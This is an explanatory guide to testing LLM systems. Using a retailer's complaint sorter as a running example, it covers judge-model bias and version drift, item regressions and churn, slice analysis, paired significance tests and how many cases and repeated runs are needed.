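Once the retailer has a reference answer, it needs a way to compare outputs with that answer. The methods below are ordered from strict to loose, each with an example of what it can miss in the complaint sorter.

| Method | How it works | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program checks that the output is identical to the reference | The label "repair" is right, but the draft reply promises a refund |
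| Code checks | A program checks length, format and required facts | The reply gives the repair time but adds a promise that nobody wrote a check for |
| Text similarity | A formula measures how closely the output resembles the reference | One added "not" reverses the meaning |
| Judge model | A language model marks the output against written criteria, called a rubric | A fluent reply misstates the returns policy |
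| Human review | Staff read the output | A pattern across thousands of replies that nobody has time to read |

Exact match works for labels, but it would reject nearly every good draft reply. Code checks can test some requirements for a reply, such as the 80-word limit, and they give the same result every time. But they can also fail a good reply, for instance if the check searches for "10 days" and the reply has "ten days".

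BLEU and ROUGE measure text similarity by counting shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning. Tiwari (2026) warns in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* that all three may fail to capture correctness. If the reference reply is "We will refund the full price within 5 days", the reply "We will not refund the full price within 5 days" contains every word of it but says the opposite. "You'll get all your money back by Friday", sent on a Monday, is correct but shares no words with the reference. A simple word-overlap measure would score the wrong reply far above the correct one.

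Because of these limits, teams use judge models. A judge can mark one reply at a time against a rubric, or compare two replies and choose the better one. It can mark the reply about Friday as correct, and it costs far less than a person. But it is another language model with its own prompt, version and settings, so it can make the same kinds of error as the model it marks. The retailer can limit the judge's role by using code to check the word count and required facts, and using the judge only to check whether the reply follows the policy.

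### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, the retailer should have staff mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare the two. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If 88% of replies are acceptable, a judge that passes every reply agrees with staff 88% of the time and detects no faults at all. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

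κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that passes everything, both kinds of agreement are 88%, so κ is zero.

Kappa still combines two errors with different consequences, so it is better to report them separately. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. Specificity is usually harder to measure, because a random sample of 200 replies would include only about 24 unacceptable ones. Staff therefore need to look for more unacceptable replies. If they rewrite the rubric after seeing where the judge went wrong, they need fresh cases to check the new version.

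*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with reference labels in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answer pairs judged by experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Every judge showed a gap of at least 33 points between the two measures. Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because getting from 84.9% to 0.51 would require 69% agreement by chance, and two equally common labels would produce only 50%. The percentage also leaves out pairs that the experts considered tied, while κ presumably includes them.

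A judge that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. The retailer therefore needs to run its own check on any judge it chooses from a public ranking.

### Position and length

When a judge compares two answers, its verdict may depend on which comes first. To test for this, show it each pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges this way on 1,200 pairs of summaries, with ties not allowed. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

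Other measurements from 2026 disagree about how common position bias still is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from the year's language-model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges that includes several older models, the first answer had an advantage on every criterion and in every language. Some newer models are still affected by order. On one set of long documents in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 55.6% of pairs when the order changed. Some judges in that study also refused to mark certain texts, mainly about criminal law. A test program should record such refusals separately, since they don't measure the quality of the answer.

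How much a judge favours one position depends on the material as well as the model. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one position by only about four percentage points. But *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries on which the same model's verdict changed with the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. The retailer should therefore test its judge on its own replies in both orders, and count a win only when the same reply wins both times. Marking each reply separately avoids the problem because the judge sees only one reply at a time.

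Studies also conflict on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length, with no judge above 0.011. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested favoured longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* is more telling because it isolates pairs that people considered equally good. When judges picked a winner from these pairs, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, and 79.4% in Spanish. Norman's correlation also covers pairs that differ in quality, which could mask such a preference. For the retailer, this bias could make an edit that asks for shorter replies look harmful, especially on Spanish complaints.

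### A judge that disagrees with itself

Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the task, and on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth differed. It took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

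This test was deliberately hard, with answers of similar quality in each pair. Their order varied at random between trials, so some of the disagreement may reflect position. When the judges scored each answer separately, the average difference was less than half a point out of ten. A forced choice between two nearly equal answers can therefore mean very little. Comparisons between old and new versions of a prompt will often involve such pairs.

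Results on other tasks vary. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o Mini marked 200 cases per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in average scores was small compared with the full range across models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Judge noise may therefore be tolerable in a broad comparison but still hide the effect of a small edit.

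Taking repeated votes from a judge model makes its verdicts steadier but not necessarily correct. Tiwari had Llama-3-8B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and it gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them. Yet its scores were 23 points too high on average, and their correlation with the average of nine people's scores was only 0.275. The nine people agreed closely with each other. Both the judge and the model that wrote the answers were small and old, so a current judge may do much better.

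### Correcting the pass rate

If the retailer knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can estimate the true pass rate. The judge passes most acceptable replies and, by mistake, some unacceptable ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

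*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 860 of 1,000 replies. The estimated share of acceptable replies is (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.66 / 0.75, or 88%. By this estimate, 880 replies were acceptable and the judge passed 836 of them, along with 24 of the 120 unacceptable ones.

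With these error rates, the raw score is too low when the true rate is above 80% and too high when it is below. The denominator, 0.75, is also the ratio of observed to true differences, so an edit that raises the true rate by four points raises the observed rate by only three.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which depend on human marks. By Lee and colleagues' formula, 200 marked replies, divided efficiently into about 150 acceptable and 50 unacceptable ones, would give the retailer an estimate of 88%, plus or minus about 5.3 points. If staff marked 200 random replies and ignored the judge, the margin would be smaller, at about 4.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same with real user votes between chatbots, where none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human marking alone on the same budget. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough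 to do so on an easier benchmark.

For a single measurement, the retailer might do better without a judge. A judge can mark every later version without new human marks, but this works only if its error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues' method still works if the share of acceptable replies changes, provided the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a reply is acceptable.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when that condition fails. Two judges marked biology answers from the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than at marking Qwen's. The raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened this false deficit to 33 points.

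Another method estimates each model's pass rate from human marks on its own answers, then refines the estimate using the judge's verdicts. This correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when the judge is poor. The same caution applies when comparing two prompts for one model. If an edit makes replies shorter, the judge may become better or worse at noticing omissions, so staff should mark some replies from both versions.

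### When the judge changes

An update to the judge can change the score even if the tested prompt stays the same. Suppose an update by the provider lowers the specificity of the retailer's judge from 0.80 to 0.70. The judge still passes 836 of the 880 acceptable replies, but it now passes 36 of the 120 unacceptable ones, up from 24. The observed rate rises from 86% to 87.2%, a false improvement of 1.2 points. If the retailer corrects the new rate with the old specificity, it gets 89.6% instead of the true 88%, and the false improvement grows to 1.6 points.

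Updates change how judge models mark, but in no consistent direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that marked school essays. All five changed how severe the marking was, and four clearly changed how closely the models agreed with human markers. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models as judges and found no reliable gain in accuracy from any of them.

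*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied three updates to models used as judges, using a fixed collection of research proposals. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made scores more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small constructed set, but the difference was not clear on the larger collection. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed when the researchers picked the top 30%. Its written comments remained specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. The same update did not cause scores to collapse in this way when the models marked computer code.

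Zhang and Yang propose a different response to each of three kinds of change. If all scores move up or down together, the retailer can adjust the scale. If the order of the replies changes, adjusting the old scores won't reproduce the new ones, so the new judge has to mark everything again. If most replies get the same score, the retailer should not use the new judge for that task.

A check of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of cases can tell these apart before the new judge goes into use. The researchers set its thresholds after seeing some of their data, and the check then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

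For the retailer, stored replies from an earlier configuration can serve as the fixed set. The replies have not changed, so if the new judge's scores differ from the old ones by more than its usual variation between runs, the judge caused the difference. The same check is worthwhile after any edit to the rubric. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent change in marking policy by keeping the judge model the same and telling it to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two.

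## How can a better average hide new failures?

An average can mislead even when the judge is stable and every mark is right. In the retailer's test of its two-line edit, the number of correct labels rose from 172 to 176 out of 200. To see what lies behind that gain, staff have to compare the two runs case by case. Some complaints are right both times and some are wrong both times. The rest are either recoveries (wrong before the edit and right after it) or item regressions (right before and wrong after). With R recoveries and G item regressions:

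net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Suppose the comparison turns up 14 recoveries and 10 item regressions. The net change is 4 and the churn is 24, so the result changed for 12% of the complaints while the score rose by two points. Splitting the cases by language shows who gained and who lost:

| Slice | Cases | Right before | Recoveries | Item regressions | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
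| English | 180 | 155 (86%) | 14 | 4 | 165 (92%) |
| Spanish | 20 | 17 (85%) | 0 | 6 | 11 (55%) |
| All | 200 | 172 (86%) | 14 | 10 | 176 (88%) |

Spanish complaints make up a tenth of the set, so their 30-point loss lowers the overall score by three points, while the English gains raise it by five. A plausible cause of the loss is the new list of key phrases, which are in English and don't appear in the Spanish complaints. Some of the 24 changes may also be noise, but only repeated runs can show whether they are.

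Published rates of item regression are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. The retailer's 10 item regressions are 5% of all complaints but 5.8% of the 172 earlier successes.

### Negative flips

Research on this problem began with image recognition, where item regressions are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that manages a photo collection. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall, but every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward to the user. Other programs that rely on the old labels may also break.

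The researchers compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random values used to start their training. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images and fix errors on another 5.2%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify text, then trained it again with a different random seed. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four tasks, but 2.3% to 4.2% of test cases went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but turned 2.8% of cases from right to wrong, eight times the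 net gain. Any retraining therefore causes some churn, so an item regression alone is weak evidence that a developer has made the model worse.

Both groups reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one. In one of Yan's experiments, this cut them from 6.4% to 2.4% of images at almost the same overall accuracy. A deployer who only has access to a provider's model cannot do this and has to find regressions on individual items by testing.

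### The toxicity-detection study

Ma and colleagues studied such deployers in 2023. They tested five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023. Those models are now old, but few later studies have examined item regressions in as many ways. The models classified 1,000 public comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, 74 of them toxic. One prompt gave a short instruction before the text, and another gave the same instruction after it. A third described toxicity in detail, and the fourth added two worked examples to the short instruction. With ten pairs of models, four prompts and two datasets, the study compared 80 updates.

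Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 updates, and in 33 of those it fell by more than five points. The same update could raise or lower accuracy depending on the material. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by an average of 16.8 points and raised it on the public comments by 11.8. The effect of an update could also depend on the prompt. On the comments, the detailed prompt was the best of the four with each of the first four models, but with the newest model the prompt with worked examples beat it by 8.7 points.

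The item regressions made up 10.9% of all predictions and occurred in both good and bad updates. Of the 33 updates that raised accuracy, 29 (87.9%) made at least one previously correct prediction wrong.

To check whether the models were already undecided on these cases, the researchers sent each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how evenly the answers split. The models were less certain, on average, about the cases that changed, but in 63.8% of item regressions all 20 answers agreed. Such agreement makes a near-even choice very unlikely. It does not prove complete certainty, since a model with a 3% chance of giving the other answer would still give the same answer all 20 times in about half of such tests.

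The item regressions were also unevenly spread. In the GitHub set, 90% of them were toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. A moderator relying on an updated model would have missed abuse that the older model caught. Among the toxic discussions, severe cases made up 54.1% of the total but 66.7% of the item regressions. Discussions that attacked code or concerned politics were also over-represented among these regressions.

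This pattern supports Ma and colleagues' advice to test slices. If the score falls on discussions that attack code, a developer at least knows where to look, whereas a fall in the total gives no idea what to fix.

The design has several limits. Each model appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual model affects 32 of the 80 results. A program that called every public comment non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any combination in the study, so accuracy on that set mostly reflected false alarms. The researchers report similar results with F1, which also penalises missed toxic comments. The slices relied on descriptions that other researchers had already attached to the GitHub discussions, and some slices were tiny. For example, only about 16 discussions contained attacks on code.

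### Churn in newer systems

More recent work finds the same pattern after other changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept prompts fixed and changed the model that graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised exact agreement with human grades by 7.3 points on one dataset and 3.1 on another, yet 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong. In the smaller update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% went from right to wrong.

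The prompt also matters. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered agreement from 56% to 36% when a single prompt asked for the grade, but raised it from 39% to 45% when the model first had to work through a list of questions about the passage. With the single prompt, the item regression rate was 28%. This fits only as a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as a share of the older model's correct grades, because agreement fell too far for the paper's description to be right. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the items that the older model had graded correctly. Some of these errors were small, since a grade of 2 instead of 3 counts as wrong.

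New failures can appear even when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced only the retriever, the component that searches for documents, and counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared in the top ten. Switching from an older keyword method to a newer retriever, E5, fixed the search for 1,422 of 3,452 general questions and broke it for 63. For 648 questions about finance, the best replacement fixed 184 searches and broke 28.

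The number of item regressions also depends on what counts as success. On questions that need several passages, the new retrievers failed on about 2% of earlier successes when finding one relevant passage was enough, and on 12% to 17% when the search had to find them all. If a system's answers depend on two documents, a test that requires only one could therefore miss most of the regressions.

All these studies compare single runs, or nearly so, so some of the changes they report may be noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and results on 21% of the questions changed by more than the study's margin for noise. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and results on 28% of the questions changed by more than that margin. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, although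 both improved in the three other subjects tested.

For Llama, Cacioli also compared these results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

Cacioli's margin is rather lenient, because a change from five correct answers in ten to seven can count as reliable. A question with a constant 50% chance of success would show a difference at least that large about half the time. If only changes of four or more answers in ten count, churn is still about 15% for Llama and 24% for Qwen, so noise does not explain most of the churn.

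The table shows several of these changes as shares of all cases. Qwen's net change differs slightly from its gain in accuracy because the table leaves out small changes.

| Change | Recoveries | Item regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New retriever (E5), general questions | 41.2% | 1.8% | +39.4 points | 43.0% |
| New retriever (BGE), finance questions | 28.4% | 4.3% | +24.1 points | 32.7% |
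| Llama 3 to 3.1, grading passages with a single prompt | 21.8% | 6.7% | +15.1 points | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, exam questions | 15.3% | 12.7% | +2.6 points | 28.0% |
| Retrained image classifier | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 | 10.4% |

The Llama and Qwen updates caused almost the same churn, but one produced about six times the net gain of the other. Because neither churn nor net gain can be inferred from the other, a test report should give R and G separately.

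### Choosing slices

Staff can define a slice by any feature they can record before they see the answers, such as the language of a complaint, the product or the customer's request. The features that an edit could plausibly affect are a good place to start. If an edit adds a list of English phrases, staff should check results by language, and if it adds a rule about dates, they should check complaints that mention a date. Slices may overlap, since a Spanish complaint can also be about a kettle. Staff can also search the results for groups that did unusually badly, but if they try enough groups, some will look bad by chance, so they need to confirm any loss found this way on fresh cases.

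When each test is slow or expensive, it helps to know which slices to rerun first. CASPER, the method of Muse and colleagues, ranks them for agents that repair software. It makes no use of the wording of a prompt edit. Instead, it samples how the changed agent behaves:

1. The old version attempts every test case. CASPER calculates ten measures from its logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edited the same file.
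2. A search program groups the cases into slices of about 5 to 19, so that cases in a slice have similar measures and mostly the same outcome.
3. The changed version attempts one to four cases from each slice.
4. A classifier, trained on earlier changes, predicts whether each slice has got worse, improved or stayed the same. It uses the change in failures and the share of the slice that was sampled.
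5. Slices predicted to be worse go to the top of the list. Within each group, those whose logs point to the largest change in the risk of failure come first.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on an agent that attempted to fix 500 real faults in open-source programs. They tried two model changes and two prompt edits. Three of these four changes raised the share of faults fixed, in one case from 37.8% to 62.4%, but each also made between 7 and 13 slices worse, out of 52 or 60. The fourth, a prompt edit that mainly reworded the instructions for handing in finished work, lowered the share of faults fixed from 56.4% to 50.6% and made 28 of 52 slices worse.

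Sampling one case per slice took 52 to 60 runs and sampling four took 208 to 240, compared with 500 for a full rerun. On a measure of how early the worsened slices appeared in the list, CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 49%, and larger samples usually gave larger gains. On changes it had not been trained on, the classifier recognised 66% to 88% of the worsened slices. It missed the most in the update from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus.

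The practical saving is probably smaller than the comparison suggests, because a random order needs no sampling runs. A slice also counted as worse after just one extra failure, which chance alone can cause. CASPER makes this more likely by grouping cases partly by whether the old version solved them in a single run, so a slice of lucky successes will tend to look worse next time, whatever the change. For 200 short complaints, the retailer would do better to rerun everything.

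### When an item regression matters

Some item regressions don't affect customers. Suppose a borderline complaint gets the right label in 55% of runs, both before and after the edit. Comparing one run from before the edit with one from after will show an item regression about 25% of the time and a recovery equally often, even though the service has not changed.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined how many item regressions might be near-ties of this sort. For five updates of small open models, they compared the old model's confidence on cases that the new model broke with its confidence on cases that the new model still got right. When one case of each kind was picked at random from a large multiple-choice test, the old model had been less confident on the broken one 74% to 84% of the time, where chance would give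 50%. In mathematics and programming, the figure was only 44% to 70%. A possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, whereas a long solution can go wrong at any step. If so, near-ties would explain more of the changes in the sorter's labels than in its draft replies, but they cannot be assumed in either.

Other item regressions matter because a single error can have serious consequences. If one of the four English cases is a complaint about a battery that caught fire, and the sorter now marks it "repair" instead of escalating it, most retailers would give up all 14 recoveries to avoid that error. Such cases are an exception to the advice to test slices, because each needs its own test. One confirmed failure should be enough to stop the release.

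It also matters that the regressions are concentrated in one group. Six regressions scattered across 200 complaints might go unnoticed, but here the error rate for customers who write in Spanish triples, from 15% to 45%, while it falls for everyone else. Staff who have learned where the old sorter makes mistakes would have no reason to check the Spanish labels more closely than before.

Keeping the old version for risky cases can avoid item regressions, but it may also give up recoveries. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the three examples they discuss, this repaired up to 40% of the item regressions, but only one example had a clear net gain, 1.8 points. In the others, the switch also lost answers that the new model had got right. Irankhah and Arif found a similar trade-off when they combined the rankings of the old and new retrievers. For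 one retriever, the number of broken general questions fell from 97 to 23, but the net gain also fell, from 1,177 to 873.

The retailer has an easier choice because it can detect the language before the sorter runs. If it used the old prompt for Spanish and the new one for English, it would get 17 + 165 = 182 labels right, compared with 176 for the new prompt alone. It would have to maintain two prompts, and it would need fresh Spanish complaints to check a decision based on only 20 cases.

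## How many cases and repeated runs are needed?

Twenty Spanish complaints are too few to establish much, and even 200 may be too few to confirm a gain of two points. The number the retailer needs depends partly on how much the results vary when nothing has changed. An A/A test measures this variation by comparing a configuration with itself, so any difference it finds is noise.

### Ten identical runs

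In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 reported problems in open-source software. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two programs for running them and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and a temperature of zero did not reduce it. One agent built on Qwen3-32B resolved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A team that got the first result before an edit and the second after it could credit the edit with a five-point improvement even if it had no effect.

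How often noise causes a false alarm also depends on the rule for raising one. In a small company experiment reported in *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 150 school mathematics problems and got scores from 81.3% to 86.0%. Reporting a regression whenever two scores differed by three points or more would have caused false alarms for 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. A test that compared the runs problem by problem raised no alarms.

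An A/A test should cover all the cases, because some are noisier than others. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) evaluated methods that rewrite the descriptions of an agent's tools to make it more efficient. With the weaker of two models, about one in eight comparisons of a description with an identical copy showed enough improvement to count as a win. Huang had first estimated the noise from the tools whose descriptions the methods left unchanged, since this needed no extra runs. With the stronger model, that estimate gave a false-win rate of zero when the directly measured rate was 9.2%, because the methods had mostly left unchanged the tools with steady results. The retailer would make the same mistake if it estimated noise only from complaints that its edits never affect.

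### The margin around a score

Even a perfectly steady sorter would score differently on a different set of complaints. The standard error of an accuracy p, measured once on n cases, is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For 172 correct labels out of 200, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200), or 2.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the sorter's accuracy before the edit was 86%, plus or minus about 4.8 points. The score after the edit, 88%, is well inside that range.

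Comparing two such intervals wastes information, however. If the retailer had tested each prompt on a separate set of 200 complaints, the margin around the two-point gain would be 6.6 points, because one set might have been easier. But both prompts labelled the same complaints, and 176 of these gave the same result twice. A paired comparison looks only at the changes:

standard error of the net change = √[(churn − net change²) / n]

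With a churn of 0.12 and a net change of 0.02, both as shares of all cases, the standard error is 2.4 points. The estimated gain is then 2 points, plus or minus 4.8. This is a more precise estimate from the same data, but it still allows for a loss of nearly three points.

### Testing 14 recoveries against 10 item regressions

McNemar's exact test applies the same idea without an approximation. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of the 24 changed complaints was as likely to be a recovery as an item regression, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 10, in either direction, which is about 0.54. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would require a split of at least 18 to 6.

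A high p-value does not show that the edit had no effect, since the test may be too small to detect one. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which used a language model to check a scanner's alerts, reported 13 wins and 7 losses against its baseline, with a p-value of 0.26. It had only 21 false alarms for testing how well the model filtered them out, and estimated that it would need about 200 to reliably detect a ten-point improvement.

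### How many cases a given change needs

The retailer can work out the size of the test beforehand. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. For paired results, the number of cases is approximately:

n = 7.85 × churn / change²

The constant, about 7.85, is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If 12% of cases change and the true gain is two percentage points, the retailer needs n = 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 2,350 complaints. With only 200, it would detect such a gain about 13% of the time.

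| True change in accuracy | Cases needed at 6% churn | At 12% churn | At 24% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,180 | 2,350 | 4,710 |
| 5 points | 190 | 380 | 750 |
| 10 points | Impossible | 90 | 190 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many cases, so a reference set of 50 to 200 cases can expose large failures but not small differences. One cell in the table shows an impossible combination, because accuracy cannot change by ten points when only 6% of the results change.

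The churn is unknown before the test, but Wang (2025) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variance of the difference between two models was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For the sorter, that is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12, which happens to match its churn. A small prompt edit may change fewer results than a change of model, so the rule could overstate the number of cases needed.

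These formulas also assume the cases are independent. Five variants of one kettle complaint tend to pass or fail together, so they add less information than five separate complaints. Huang calculates uncertainty from the 20 tools in the benchmark, not its 344 tasks, because all the tasks for one tool depend on the same description.

### When a slice looks worse

Among the Spanish complaints, 6 items regressed and none recovered. The p-value from McNemar's test is the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03. That is below 0.05 and would be fair evidence of harm if staff had decided before the run to check Spanish in particular.

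The Spanish result is weaker evidence if they looked through ten slices and picked out the worst. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of ten independent slices, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk is lower in very small slices, because fewer than six changes cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Bhardwaj uses Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten slices, the smallest must be at most 0.05 / 10, the next at most 0.05 / 9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The Spanish result's p-value exceeds the first threshold, 0.005. Nine item regressions and no recoveries would have met it.

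The correction does not make the loss any less likely to be real. The retailer can keep the old prompt for Spanish while it compares the two prompts on fresh Spanish complaints only. If the true rates were 30% of items regressing and none recovering, about 40 complaints would very probably confirm the loss.

### More runs or more cases?

Running each complaint several times costs little, while each new complaint needs a label from experienced staff. Whether repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. Wang splits it into two parts, one between cases and one between runs of the same case. For a comparison of two prompts with k runs of each case:

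variance of the measured change = (between + within / k) / n

Here "between" is how much the edit's true effect varies from case to case, and "within" is how much the result for one case varies from run to run. Running each case more times shrinks only the "within" term, but adding cases shrinks both terms.

In the retailer's ten invented runs of one configuration, 16 of the 200 complaints had labels that changed between runs. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is at most 0.25, so the average within-case variance is at most 16 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.02. Comparing two such prompts doubles this limit to 0.04. The total variance for a single run is about 0.12, so at least 0.08 comes from differences between cases. The draft replies probably vary more from run to run, so the table assumes the reverse split for them.

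| Design | Model calls per prompt | Standard error for labels (between 0.08, within 0.04) | Standard error for replies (between 0.04, within 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, 1 run | 200 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 cases, 5 runs | 1,000 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 cases, 20 runs | 4,000 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 cases, 1 run | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

Even 20 runs hardly help for the labels, and only more complaints will make that estimate much more precise. Five runs are worthwhile for the replies, but further runs add less and less.

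In most comparisons on published benchmarks, Wang found more variation between repeated answers to the same question than between questions, especially at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy of about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05 if the comparison is unpaired and uses one run. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. On one benchmark at a temperature of 0.2, however, variation between questions was larger, so extra runs would have helped less.

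Estimates based on A/A tests alone can overstate how much repeated runs help. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical noise level in their data, nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs are enough to detect a one-point improvement. Arnob estimates that five runs of 150 problems would reduce the smallest reliably detectable change from 8.15 points to 3.6. Both calculations count only the noise between runs, because the true effect in an A/A test is zero on every case, whereas a real edit helps some cases and harms others. The calculations are valid for testing whether an agent has improved on exactly these problems, but a deployer usually wants to know whether it will do better on future ones.

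### No failures, and success every time

The failure rate may be above zero even if a test finds no failures. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of about 3 / n, known as the rule of three. After 200 complaints without a dangerous reply, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the retailer would need about 3,000 complaints without a failure.

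The cases must be independent and resemble those in actual use. If the retailer runs one complaint about a burning battery 300 times without a failure, and the runs are independent, it can conclude that the sorter fails on that complaint less than 1% of the time, but it learns little about other battery complaints.

Some uses require success every time, such as an agent that processes the same kind of payment each day. For these, researchers report pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs would succeed on all eight runs of a task only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), assuming that the runs are independent and every task is equally hard. If the failures are concentrated in a few tasks, pass^8 is higher for the same 90% average.

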